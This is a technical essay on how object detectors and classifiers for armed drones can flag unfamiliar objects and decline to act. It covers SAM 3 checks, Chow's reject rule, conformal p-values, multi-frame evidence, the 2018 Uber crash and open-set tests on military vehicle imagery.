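Given a photograph of a teddy bear against a snowy background, SAM 3 outlined the toy correctly when prompted with "teddy bear", but also outlined it with high confidence when prompted with "polar bear". Liang and colleagues report that models often produced accurate outlines for misleading names, so an accurate outline is not evidence that the name is right. The images are artificial and were chosen to mislead, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary scenes. But an unedited image of a tractor on a road between military vehicles would also combine a similar shape with a misleading setting.

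Open-vocabulary detectors can also reject objects that are present, depending on how the prompt describes them. Wu, Liu and Zhen found that SAM 3 accepted "glass" on 93% of images of transparent objects but "see-through object" on only 1%. An internal map located the objects almost equally well for both phrases, so the presence score caused most of the difference. On photographs of animals that blend into their surroundings, SAM 3 accepted the animal's name on 67% of the images and "camouflaged animal" on 6%.

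For a drone that does not strike unless the model confirms a target, these failures lead to missed targets instead of wrongful strikes. They also make the system harder to test, because a result for "truck" may not hold for "lorry" or "military truck", so changing one word could require a new test.

### A second opinion on the detector's label

An open-vocabulary model can also check another detector's output. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that OmDet, an open-vocabulary detector, often detected objects that were not in the image, and that cross-checking between detectors reduced these errors. Carion and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replaced SAM 3's presence score with a separately trained vision-language model's prediction. Accuracy in deciding whether an object was present rose from 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.94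 for people.

Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, use SAM 3 to check the labels of an ordinary closed-set detector. The method has four steps:

1. The detector reports its boxes and labels as usual.
2. SAM 3 receives the image and each different label as a prompt. If the detector reports three trucks and a tank, the prompts are "truck" and "tank".
3. The software looks for SAM 3 boxes with the same label that overlap the detector's box, with an IoU of at least 0.2.
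4. If one of those boxes has a confidence above a threshold, the software accepts the object as familiar. Otherwise it flags the object as unknown.

The familiarity score is the highest SAM 3 confidence among the overlapping boxes, or zero if no boxes overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the detector labels an elephant "cow". SAM 3 finds no cow at that position, so the software flags the elephant.

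Prompting only with the label under suspicion avoids the query-list problem, because nobody has to list elephants, tractors or buses. The check is also more independent than an ensemble, whose networks all learn from the same images and can share the same mistake. SAM 3 learned from different images and from about four million distinct phrases, including hard negatives.

The table gives FPR95 on the VOS benchmark, with Deformable DETR as the detector. RONIN, the earlier method closest in design, uses an image generator to redraw the object to match the detector's label, then compares the result with the original. UNI-OOD (Li et al., CVPR 2026) uses two copies of CLIP, one for the object and one for its background, and needs a small amount of training on the known classes.

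| Method | PASCAL VOC, COCO | PASCAL VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONIN | 25.4% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 23.3% |
| UNI-OOD | 22.2% | 14.3% | 11.3% | 3.7% |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 6.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

SAM3-O2D2, which is not trained on the known classes, does far better than UNI-OOD on the COCO images and slightly worse on OpenImages. Part of the weaker result with PASCAL VOC and OpenImages may come from labelling errors in the benchmark, since SAM 3 confirmed a bottle that was present in one "unknown" image. The figures for SAM3-O2D2 and RONIN come from small samples of at most 400 images per set.

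The benchmark is also flawed because it never puts familiar and unfamiliar objects in the same image. A SAM 3 box anywhere in the image is therefore good evidence that the detector's label is right. Dropping the overlap requirement lowered the FPR95 in all four pairings and left it below 1% in one. Görnhardt and colleagues recognised that dropping the requirement would fail in practice, so they kept it. They then tested the method on the full COCO validation set, where both kinds of object can appear in the same image. The FPR95 was 16.2% with the overlap requirement, 20.6% without it and 51.2% for RONIN.

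The 16.2% figure is more relevant for a drone over a farm where trucks may also be present. The increase from 6.6% is consistent with the concern that a real truck can raise SAM 3's presence score for every object in view. But the two tests used different images, so the increase may have other causes.

On PASCAL VOC with COCO, the FPR95 also rose as objects got smaller, from 3.7% for large objects to 14.5% for medium ones and 21.7% for small ones. An 80-by-40-pixel vehicle counts as medium under COCO's definition. The FPR95 was 10.8% in poor light and 6.5% in good light. Inaccurate boxes made almost no difference, even with each edge shifted by up to a quarter of the box's width or height.

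The errors are easy to inspect because each one is a box that SAM 3 either did or didn't return. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the boxes on familiar images, nearly all of the 5% that the software rejected were the detector's own mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box around nothing. These made up 4.73 percentage points, and the other 0.27 were real familiar objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm. The check can therefore also catch a tank that the detector has labelled "truck", which most familiarity scores aren't designed to do.

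Some of the remaining errors depend on what a name covers. SAM 3 confirmed a pineapple as a "potted plant" but did not confirm an armchair as a "chair". A tractor could similarly pass as a "truck". The unfamiliar objects in the benchmark were unfamiliar only to the detector being checked. SAM 3 has probably learned from many pictures of elephants, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle a vehicle that is rare in its own training data.

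The check takes about 0.1 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, not counting the detector. Encoding the image takes 63 milliseconds, and prompting with one label adds 36. Three labels add 53, because SAM 3 can process them at the same time. The fastest version of RONIN takes 0.48 seconds. SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters, so it would be much slower on a small drone's onboard computer, if it could run at all.

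Görnhardt and colleagues suggest limiting processing time by checking at most three labels per image. If the detector reports more than three, SAM 3 checks the three with the lowest average confidence and the software accepts the rest. This saves little time and would be dangerous on an armed drone because it skips the labels with the highest confidence, and a tractor labelled "truck" at 0.91 would probably be among them. It would be safer not to act on unchecked labels.

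### Aerial images and similar vehicles

None of these results is specific to vehicles seen from above. The main tests used everyday photographs and road scenes, and Miller and colleagues added specialised image sets of traffic signs, types of place and food.

SAM 3 may well perform worse on military images. Carion and colleagues state that it struggles with fine distinctions outside its usual subjects, such as types of aircraft, and with unusual kinds of image, such as thermal images. On RF100-VL, a collection of specialised detection tasks, its average precision was 15.2 without examples and 36.5 after training on ten examples. On ODinW13, a collection of more ordinary tasks, the corresponding scores were 61.0 and 71.8.

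A developer could therefore train SAM 3 on a small set of aerial images, but this may make it worse at returning nothing when an object is absent. When Wu, Liu and Zhen trained the whole model on tasks such as finding shadows and edges, its score for presence decisions on SA-Co/Gold fell from 0.815 to 0.740. Adjusting far fewer parameters instead lowered it to 0.707. Training on vehicles might do less harm than training on those tasks, but developers would have to repeat the tests for absent objects afterwards.

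The same paper mentions SegEarth-OV3, which uses SAM 3's presence score to discard classes that are absent from satellite and aerial images. SegEarth-OV3 labels whole scenes, though, and deciding that an image contains no lake is much easier than deciding that a vehicle 80 pixels long is not a truck.

Distinctions between similar vehicles are harder still to express in words. Unlike "truck" and "tractor", which name objects with different shapes, "military truck" and "civilian truck" may name the same chassis with different paint, cargo or owners, and SAM 3 accepts only short phrases with one or two attributes. If the visible difference is small, the model may rely on the surroundings, as it seems to have done with the teddy bear in the snow. A useful test would prompt with "truck" on aerial images of tractors, buses and wrecks, with and without real trucks in view, and report the share of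 these other objects accepted as trucks at each vehicle size. Without such results, the low error rates on everyday photographs are not evidence that these models can tell a farm vehicle from a target.

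## Turning a score into a decision to decline

A confidence or familiarity score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. The right threshold depends partly on facts the network can't supply, such as how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how many unfamiliar objects are in the area. A score that does well on a benchmark can therefore still be a poor basis for a strike.

### Chow's rule

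The classic rule for abstaining compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of abstaining. In early work on character recognition, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to a 1970 paper by Chow.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W and abstaining costs D. If the most likely class is right with probability p, an answer costs (1 − p) × W on average. The classifier should abstain when

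(1 − p) × W > D, or equivalently p < 1 − D/W

If the penalty for a wrong answer is five times the penalty for abstaining, the classifier should abstain when its leading class has a probability below 0.8. A half-hidden vehicle with a 55% chance of being a truck falls below this threshold, because answering "truck" would carry an average penalty of 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, compared with 1 for abstaining. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 200 times as large, the threshold rises to 0.995. With three classes, the leading class always has a probability of at least one third, so the classifier never abstains if the penalty for abstaining is more than two thirds of the penalty for a wrong answer.

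Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But errors matter when they move a probability across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a classifier overstates its confidence in "truck" but not in "tank", developers could set a higher threshold for trucks.

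The losses assigned to different outcomes are hard to set. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, note that these losses often have different physical units. Missing an artillery piece and killing a farmer have no common unit, and a ratio of losses can't replace the legal rules on doubt about a target.

### Coverage and selective risk

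Selective classification lets developers limit how often a classifier answers wrongly or declines to answer, instead of assigning penalties to these outcomes. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) cites 2010 work on the method by El-Yaniv and colleagues, and dates its wider use with deep networks to a 2017 paper by Geifman and El-Yaniv. Coverage is the share of familiar objects that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Developers can set a minimum coverage and minimize risk, or set a maximum risk and maximize coverage.

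The hypothetical calibration test on 200 tanks, trucks and artillery pieces gives these results:

| Abstain below a confidence of | Objects answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 200 | 100% | 54 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 180 | 90% | 44 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 140 | 70% | 28 | 20% |

Abstention works well only if wrong answers tend to receive lower confidence than correct ones. Here, about half of the wrong answers have a confidence above 0.8, so abstaining on 30% of the objects lowers the risk by only seven percentage points. The test also contains no unfamiliar objects, so it can't show whether the classifier abstains on tractors.

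### Why a confidence threshold can fail

Chow's rule requires the probability that a label is correct given everything the drone might encounter, but softmax confidence covers only the known classes. Suppose that 40% of the objects that look like a certain vehicle are trucks, 1% are tanks and 59% are unfamiliar. A classifier trained only on the known classes, and perfectly calibrated on them, would divide 40 by 41 and report "truck" with 97.6% confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, the drone's software would accept that label, although Chow's rule applied to the true probability of 40% would decline it.

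Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove a surprising result about this case. When the unfamiliar objects form one class that is absent from training, the best rule rejects an object if its confidence is too high:

max_k P(k | x, known) ≥ max_k P(k | x) / (1 − t)

The left side is the confidence among known classes, P(k | x) is the true probability of class k, and t is the highest acceptable probability that the object is unfamiliar. If t is 0.5, the limit for this vehicle is 0.40/0.5, or 80%. The classifier's confidence of 97.6% is above the limit, so the rule rejects the vehicle. If 97% of similar objects were trucks, 1% tanks and 2% unfamiliar, the confidence would be 99% and the limit 194%, so the rule would accept the object.

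Confidence far above the true probability suggests that the calculation has left out many unfamiliar objects. The classifier doesn't know the true probability, so the formula explains the failure but can't be used as a test. Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that any fixed confidence threshold will, in some cases, give a different decision from the best rule. The highest logit can fail for the same reason, because it contains no information about the unfamiliar objects.

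### One rule for doubtful and unfamiliar objects

A drone needs to decline both when it can't tell which known class an object belongs to and when the object belongs to none. Franc and colleagues derive one rule for both situations. It uses three costs: ε₁ for rejecting a familiar object, ε₂ for accepting an unfamiliar one and ε₃ for correctly rejecting an unfamiliar one. Let π be the share of objects that are unfamiliar, p_I(x) and p_O(x) the probability densities of image x among familiar and unfamiliar objects, and r(x) the expected cost of mislabelling the object if it is familiar. For each possible image, the two choices contribute these amounts to the average cost:

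accept: (1 − π) p_I(x) r(x) + π p_O(x) ε₂

reject: (1 − π) p_I(x) ε₁ + π p_O(x) ε₃

Dividing both by (1 − π) p_I(x) and rearranging gives the rule to accept when

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) < ε₁

where g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x) measures how much more common the image is among unfamiliar objects than among familiar ones. If there are no unfamiliar objects, π is zero and the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

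If a wrong label has a cost of 1, r is 0.024 for the vehicle classified with 97.6% confidence. This example sets ε₁ to 0.2, ε₂ to 1 and ε₃ to 0. Images like this one are about seven times as common among familiar objects as among unfamiliar ones, so g is 0.144. In an area with ten unfamiliar objects for every familiar one, the left side is 0.024 + 10 × 0.144, or about 1.46, and the rule rejects the vehicle. With ten familiar objects for every unfamiliar one, the left side is 0.024 + 0.1 × 0.144, or about 0.04, and the rule accepts it. The right decision therefore depends on the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar objects in the area, even when the image and the network's output are the same.

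Franc and colleagues also replace the penalties with limits, such as a minimum share of familiar objects accepted and a maximum share of unfamiliar ones. The best score still has the form r(x) + μg(x), where the constant μ depends on the limits. Developers therefore need two scores, r(x) for likely misclassification and g(x) for unfamiliarity.

In a synthetic example, the researchers required a method to accept at least 70% of familiar objects and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. With the unfamiliarity score alone, 15.7% of the accepted familiar objects had the wrong label. Combining it with the misclassification score reduced this to 13.3%, and the misclassification score alone could not meet the limits. The unfamiliarity score had the higher AUROC, but the misclassification score did better on a measure that also counts whether objects are named correctly. A developer's choice of method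 could therefore depend on which measure a paper reports.

Narasimhan and colleagues reach a rule of the same form after limiting the share of all objects that the software may reject. They call the problem selective classification with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) explains that, unlike ordinary OOD detection, this problem also treats misclassified familiar objects as ones to reject. This suits a drone that may strike tanks but not trucks, because mistaking a familiar truck for a tank is as serious an error as mistaking an unfamiliar tractor for one.

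In practice, developers know neither g nor π. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two ways to approximate the rule. One combines existing scores and needs only training data on familiar objects. The other also learns from a mixed sample of familiar and unfamiliar objects collected where the classifier will be used. For a drone, such a sample could come from earlier flights over the area, but it would go out of date when the traffic changed.

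### The effect of base rates

The share of unfamiliar objects can matter more than the choice of score. Suppose a detector labels 5 real targets and 50 unfamiliar objects, such as tractors and buses, as targets. Without a further check, only 9% of the labelled objects are targets. A familiarity test that keeps 95% of targets accepts an average of 4.75 of the 5.

PLUM's FPR95 with Faster R-CNN ranged from 13.9% to 44.2%. At 44.2%, the test accepts about 22 unfamiliar objects along with the targets, so 18% of the accepted objects are targets. At 13.9%, it accepts about 7 unfamiliar objects, and the share of targets rises to 41%. Even at the lower rate, unfamiliar objects outnumber targets among the objects the drone might strike.

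Franc and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = (1 − π)φ / ((1 − π)φ + πρ)

where φ is the share of familiar objects accepted and ρ is the share of unfamiliar objects accepted. The table keeps the five targets and varies the number of unfamiliar objects that carry a target label.

| Unfamiliar objects | Precision at an FPR95 of 44.2% | Precision at an FPR95 of 13.9% | Highest FPR95 that gives 95% precision |
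|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 87% | 5% |
| 50 | 18% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 2% | 6% | 0.05% |

To reach 95% precision in the original example, the test can accept at most 0.5% of the unfamiliar objects, about one twenty-eighth of PLUM's best rate. A stricter threshold could reduce that rate, but it would also reject more targets, which would lower the limit. If the test kept only three of the five targets, the limit would fall to about 0.3%.

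A classifier with 95% precision overall can still accept some objects that are much less than 95% likely to be targets. Suppose 90 of 100 accepted objects each have a 99% chance of being a target, and the other ten each have a 59% chance. The average is 95%, but Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would decline the last ten. Accepting those ten exposes people near any of them to a much higher risk than average.

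### What conformal p-values guarantee

Conformal methods let developers choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) compares each new object with a calibration set of familiar objects kept out of training. The p-value, like PLUM's rank, is one plus the number of calibration objects that score no higher than the new one, divided by one plus the size of the set. With 199 calibration trucks and a limit of 0.05, the software flags a new object if at most nine of the trucks score no higher than it does.

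If the new object is a truck from the same population as the 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of falling among the lowest ten, where the software would wrongly flag it. This holds for any score, whatever the shape of its distribution.

The guarantee limits how often the software wrongly rejects familiar objects, but not how often it wrongly accepts unfamiliar ones. Suppose the software ignored the image and gave every object a random score. It would still wrongly reject only 5% of trucks, as promised, but it would also accept 95% of tractors. A drone's missed targets would therefore be limited, but there would be no limit on how often it mistook a tractor for a target, an error that could kill a farmer.

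Even for trucks, the 5% is an average over many possible calibration sets. A developer has only one, and the trucks in it may score unusually high or low. With 199 calibration trucks, the true false-alarm rate would usually lie between about 2% and 8%, and with 1,999 it would usually lie between about 4% and 6%. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the stated rate holds for the developer's own calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This stronger guarantee can make the test worse at detecting unfamiliar objects.

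The calculation also assumes that new trucks resemble the calibration trucks. Snow, a different camera or an unsuitable calibration set can break this assumption. Lee and colleagues took PLUM's reference boxes from the detector's training images and measured how far this could raise the false-alarm rate above the chosen level. The largest excess in any group of boxes was 5.2 percentage points, so a nominal 5% could become about 10%.

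Using one calibration set for many objects also makes their p-values dependent, because an unusual set affects all of them together. Fisher's combination test, a common way to pool p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that if a developer uses it to check whether a batch contains any unfamiliar objects, and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%.

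The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of flags that are wrong, remains valid. But a wrong flag is a truck reported as unfamiliar, so the procedure doesn't limit the share of accepted objects that are tractors.

### Looking more than once

A drone with a video camera can check an object in several frames before it acts. Suppose the software accepts 14% of unfamiliar objects and 95% of targets in each frame, and requires an object to pass in all five frames. If the errors in different frames are independent, it accepts 0.14⁵, or about 0.005%, of unfamiliar objects, but also only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of targets.

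A rule that requires four passes out of five rejects fewer targets. If errors are independent, it keeps 98% of targets and accepts 0.17% of unfamiliar objects, which would meet the 0.5% limit in the earlier example. A rule that accepts an object as soon as it passes once would accept 53% of unfamiliar objects over five frames, so a drone that keeps checking until the object passes is more dangerous than one that checks once.

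Errors in different frames are unlikely to be independent, though. Consecutive frames show the same tractor from nearly the same angle, and the same network processes all of them. If the network accepts the tractor in one frame, it will probably accept it in the next. With fully correlated errors, a network using five frames still accepts 14% of unfamiliar objects and 95% of targets, the same as with one frame.

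Real errors probably lie in between. Suppose 10% of unfamiliar objects resemble trucks so closely that they pass in every frame, and the other 90% each have a 4.4% chance of passing in any one frame. The acceptance rate is again 14% after one frame, but it falls only to 10% after five. If errors on real targets were independent, precision in the example with 5 targets and 50 unfamiliar objects would rise from 41% after one frame to 44% after five. Further frames would lose more targets and still accept the same lookalikes.

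More varied views could make errors less alike. A second pass from another direction might show a tractor's open sides, and a thermal camera might show an engine in a different place. Developers would have to measure the benefit by following the same unfamiliar objects through whole approaches, because results from separate photographs can't show how errors persist. Lee and colleagues mention combining evidence over video frames only as future work.

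### The Uber crash in 2018

A label that keeps changing can itself be a warning sign, but only if the software keeps a record of the changes. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

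| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
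| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software tracked her for more than five seconds but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber's system had an output for unknown objects, the label "other". But the software treated an object with that label as stationary and did not consider it an obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path. An "unknown" label is useful only if it leads to a safe response. For the car, that would have meant slowing down, and for an armed drone it would mean holding fire.

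Concern about false alarms also delayed the response. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had programmed the system to hold back planned braking for one second after it detected an emergency, in case the detection was false. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the system sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, too late for the operator to prevent the crash. Drone designers could face similar pressure to suppress "unknown" flags if the software often rejects real targets.

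The crash had causes besides the software. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact, but this is the company's own account and concerns a case it already knew about.

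The crash was not an open-set error in the strict sense, because "pedestrian" was a known class, but it is still relevant to drones. A drone's software could count how often an object's label changes and decline when the label doesn't settle. If the label switches between "truck", "artillery" and "unknown" over five frames and ends on "truck", the software should not ignore the other four results. Counting changes would not catch a tractor that the network labels "truck" in every frame, so a stable label is only weak evidence that the label is right.

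### How much testing a low error rate requires

In the example with 50 unfamiliar objects, 95% precision requires an acceptance rate of no more than 0.5%. A test can support that claim only if it includes enough unfamiliar objects. If the true rate is q, the chance that the software accepts none of n independent objects is (1 − q)ⁿ. To support a rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, a test with no acceptances needs

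0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 598, or about 600 objects. If the software accepts one unfamiliar object, the test needs about 950, and if it accepts two, about 1,260. For the 0.05% limit that applies with 500 unfamiliar objects, even a test with no acceptances needs about 6,000.

A system's true acceptance rate also has to be well below the limit for the system to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 598 objects without an error. At 0.01%, the chance is 94%.

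Developers can use a conformal test to limit wrongly accepted objects by calibrating it on unfamiliar objects instead of familiar ones. For example, the software could accept a new object only if it scores higher than every tractor, bus and wreck in the calibration set. With 199 such objects, the software would wrongly accept at most 0.5% of similar objects on average. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5% for their particular calibration set, the developers would again need 598 objects. They would also have to check how many real targets still passed, which might be very few if lookalikes scored as high as trucks.

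The test objects must be independent. Six hundred frames of 30 tractors, 20 frames each, may contain little more information than 30 photographs. If all the frames of a given tractor produced the same result, a test with no acceptances would support only the claim that the acceptance rate is below about 9.5%. Developers also can't adjust the threshold after seeing the results and then count the same objects as a fresh test.

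The result applies only to the mixture of objects in the test. If the 600 objects are 500 cows and 100 tractors, and the software accepts none, the test supports an acceptance rate below 0.5% for that mixture but only below about 3% for tractors alone. If the 50 unfamiliar objects in the earlier example were all tractors, a 3% acceptance rate would give a precision of about 76%.

Developers would need about 3,600 objects to support a 0.5% claim separately for tractors, buses, wrecks, farm machines, civilian lorries and construction vehicles. Separate claims for summer and winter would double that number, and developers would need new results after retraining the network. If the sample includes no combine harvesters, even a perfect result gives no upper bound on the fraction of them the drone would accept.

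## Open-set tests on military target imagery

Published tests on military images include far too little variety to support a claim of low error. For example, two open-set tests on the US Army's vehicle images hold out only three to six vehicle types at a time. Tests on military images are still more relevant to a target classifier than tests on zebras or house numbers, because the known and unfamiliar objects are all vehicles or guns.

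### The DSIAC images

Both tests use a database that the US Army made for ATR developers. Researchers usually call it DSIAC, after the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, which distributes it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes 600,000 visible and mid-wave infrared images of people, military vehicles and civilian vehicles, and states that only researchers in NATO countries may use them. *FDCT* (2025) reports 340,200 visible and 174,600 infrared frames of ten vehicle classes. Eight of the classes are military, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and two are civilian, a pickup and a "sport vehicle".

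*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) describes the infrared camera, which had 640 by 480 pixels and a narrow field of view, 3.4 degrees wide. At 1,000 metres, each pixel therefore covers about 9 centimetres, and a vehicle seven metres long, seen from the side, spans about 75 pixels. At 3,000 metres it spans about 25.

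### The category-aware binary classifier

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) used eight of the vehicle types, including both civilian ones, in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, written partly at the US Army Research Laboratory. They made three random splits, each with five types as known classes and the other three held out. They cropped each vehicle using the boxes supplied with the database, so the test covers classification but not detection.

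Their method trains an ordinary closed-set classifier together with one yes-or-no classifier for each known class. The ordinary classifier picks the most likely class, and the yes-or-no classifier for that class then accepts or rejects the object. Suppose the ordinary classifier labels the tractor "truck" with 97.6% confidence. If the yes-or-no classifier for trucks gives the tractor a score of 0.7, below the paper's threshold of 0.9, the software flags it as unknown.

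Safaei and colleagues call the added part a category-aware binary classifier. Training each yes-or-no classifier on every image of every other class would give it far more negative examples than positive ones and bias it towards "no". For each training image, they therefore update only the classifier for the correct class and the one for the wrong class that comes closest to accepting the image:

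L = −ln p_y − min_(i≠y) ln(1 − p_i)

where p_y is the score from the correct class's yes-or-no classifier and p_i is the score from another class's. If a truck scores 0.9 for "truck", 0.3 for "tank" and 0.05 for "artillery", the loss is 0.11 + 0.36, or about 0.46. The artillery score contributes nothing.

The truck classifier therefore learns mainly to separate trucks from the most similar known vehicles. Like YOLO detectors that use sigmoid scores, it could still accept the tractor because the tractor has wheels and a cab.

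The table gives the average AUROC on DSIAC for the new method and two simpler ones.

| Images | Maximum softmax probability | OpenMax | Category-aware binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, 1,000 m | 96.1% | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Visible, 2,000 m | 89.4% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Visible, 3,000 m | 89.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Visible, all three ranges | 94.7% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Infrared, 1,000 m | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
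| Infrared, 2,000 m | 94.9% | 93.4% | 96.2% |
| Infrared, 3,000 m | 86.1% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Infrared, all three ranges | 92.0% | 90.8% | 92.9% |

The new method has the highest average in every row, but its lead on the combined ranges is under one point, less than the variation between repeated runs. At 3,000 metres, its results had a standard deviation of 7.3 points in visible light and 8.6 in infrared. The choice of held-out vehicles may therefore affect the results more than the method does.

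Safaei and colleagues also measured accuracy when the software had to give one of six answers, the five known classes or "unknown". The new method's lead was larger on this measure. On the combined visible images, it was right 86.3% of the time, against 81.6% for OpenMax and 81.1% for the maximum softmax probability. OpenMax was slightly ahead only on visible images at 3,000 metres (81.8% against 81.2%). These figures depend on each method's threshold, and they give equal weight to confusing two known military vehicles and accepting a pickup as a target.

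Much of the benefit in visible light came from how the yes-or-no classifiers were trained. When the researchers replaced their own loss function with the standard one, AUROC on the combined visible images fell from 94.9% to 90.7%, below the result for the maximum softmax probability.

If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar vehicles followed bell curves of equal width, the new method's AUROC of 94.9% would mean an FPR95 of about 25%. In the earlier example with 5 targets and 50 unfamiliar objects, the software would accept about 13 of the unfamiliar objects, and 27% of the accepted objects would be targets. These figures are rough estimates because real scores may not follow such curves.

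The published averages also don't separate civilian vehicles from military ones. A random choice of three of these eight types omits both the pickup and the sport vehicle about 36% of the time.

### Tracked and wheeled vehicles in infrared

Cuellar and colleagues used fixed groups of vehicles, which makes their results easier to interpret. They used only the infrared images, divided into 11 classes, and shrank the image of each vehicle to 32 by 32 pixels.

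The method leaves the main classifier unchanged and adds a second network, trained on the same images to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training needs no examples of unfamiliar objects. The developer records the mean and standard deviation of the output for each class. If trucks average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new object with a truck output of 0.80 gets a normalised truck score of −2. The software multiplies each class's normalised score by the main classifier's confidence in that class, and rejects the object if the highest product is below a threshold.

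The table compares the method's AUROC with the best of three existing methods in each test.

| Known classes | Unfamiliar classes | New method | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military classes | Pickup, SUV, T-72 tank, ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle | 89.7% | 79.6% |
| Five tracked classes | Six wheeled classes, including the pickup and SUV | 79% | 67% |
| Six wheeled classes, including the pickup and SUV | Five tracked classes | 87% | 80% |

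The second test is the most relevant to a drone that hunts tanks. The classifier was trained only on tracked military vehicles, yet it rated a wheeled vehicle or gun as more familiar than a tracked vehicle in about one pair in five. If the scores follow bell curves, as assumed before, a threshold that accepts 95% of the tracked vehicles would also accept about 70% of the wheeled ones. The small image size may partly explain this, since wheels and tracks cover few pixels.

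The well-trained ordinary classifier of Vaze and colleagues, one of the existing methods, had an AUROC of about 80% in the first and third tests but 53% in the second, close to guessing. A developer who ran only the first test would not have discovered this weakness. In that test, replacing the new method's small network with a ResNet-18 raised accuracy on the known classes from 82.9% to 83.8% but made it harder to tell known from unknown objects, lowering AUROC from 89.7% to 82.2%.

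The size of the new method's lead is uncertain. In the paper's CIFAR-10 results, the accuracy and AUROC of each existing method have identical digits, such as 78.13% and 0.7813, which suggests a copying error. The DSIAC figures don't show this pattern, but they come from the same comparison.

Neither DSIAC paper explains how it divided the frames between training and testing. If nearly identical frames of the same vehicle went into both sets, the familiar vehicles would be unrealistically easy to recognise. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on detecting known targets in the same infrared images, distinguishes tests at the ranges used in training from tests at longer ranges. An open-set test at longer ranges could show whether software flags a distant tank as unfamiliar only because it looks small.

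### Unknown targets in radar images

Much of the other military work uses MSTAR, a US collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR builds an image from echoes recorded as the aircraft moves. Researchers usually use ten classes, mostly armoured vehicles and artillery, plus a bulldozer and a truck. In the standard test, the training images were taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees, so the viewing angle hardly changes.

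Radar researchers had worked on open-set recognition for ATR before Safaei and colleagues published what they describe as the first paper on it. Zelnio and Pavy (2019), in *Open set SAR target classification*, combined a neural network with a type of support vector machine. *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images* adapts OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class after training. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) instead generates artificial classes during training to cover uncertain areas, then gives each object a score to guide the decision. These artificial classes have the same limitation as virtual outliers.

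A drone's software has to find objects as well as classify them, so testing on whole scenes is closer to its task than testing on images already cropped to the target. In *Radar target recognition based on open set YOLO*, Meucci, Ghio and colleagues (2022) trained a YOLO detector on scenes made from MSTAR images and tested it on scenes containing both known and unknown targets. They developed two ways of processing the detector's output to flag the unknown ones.

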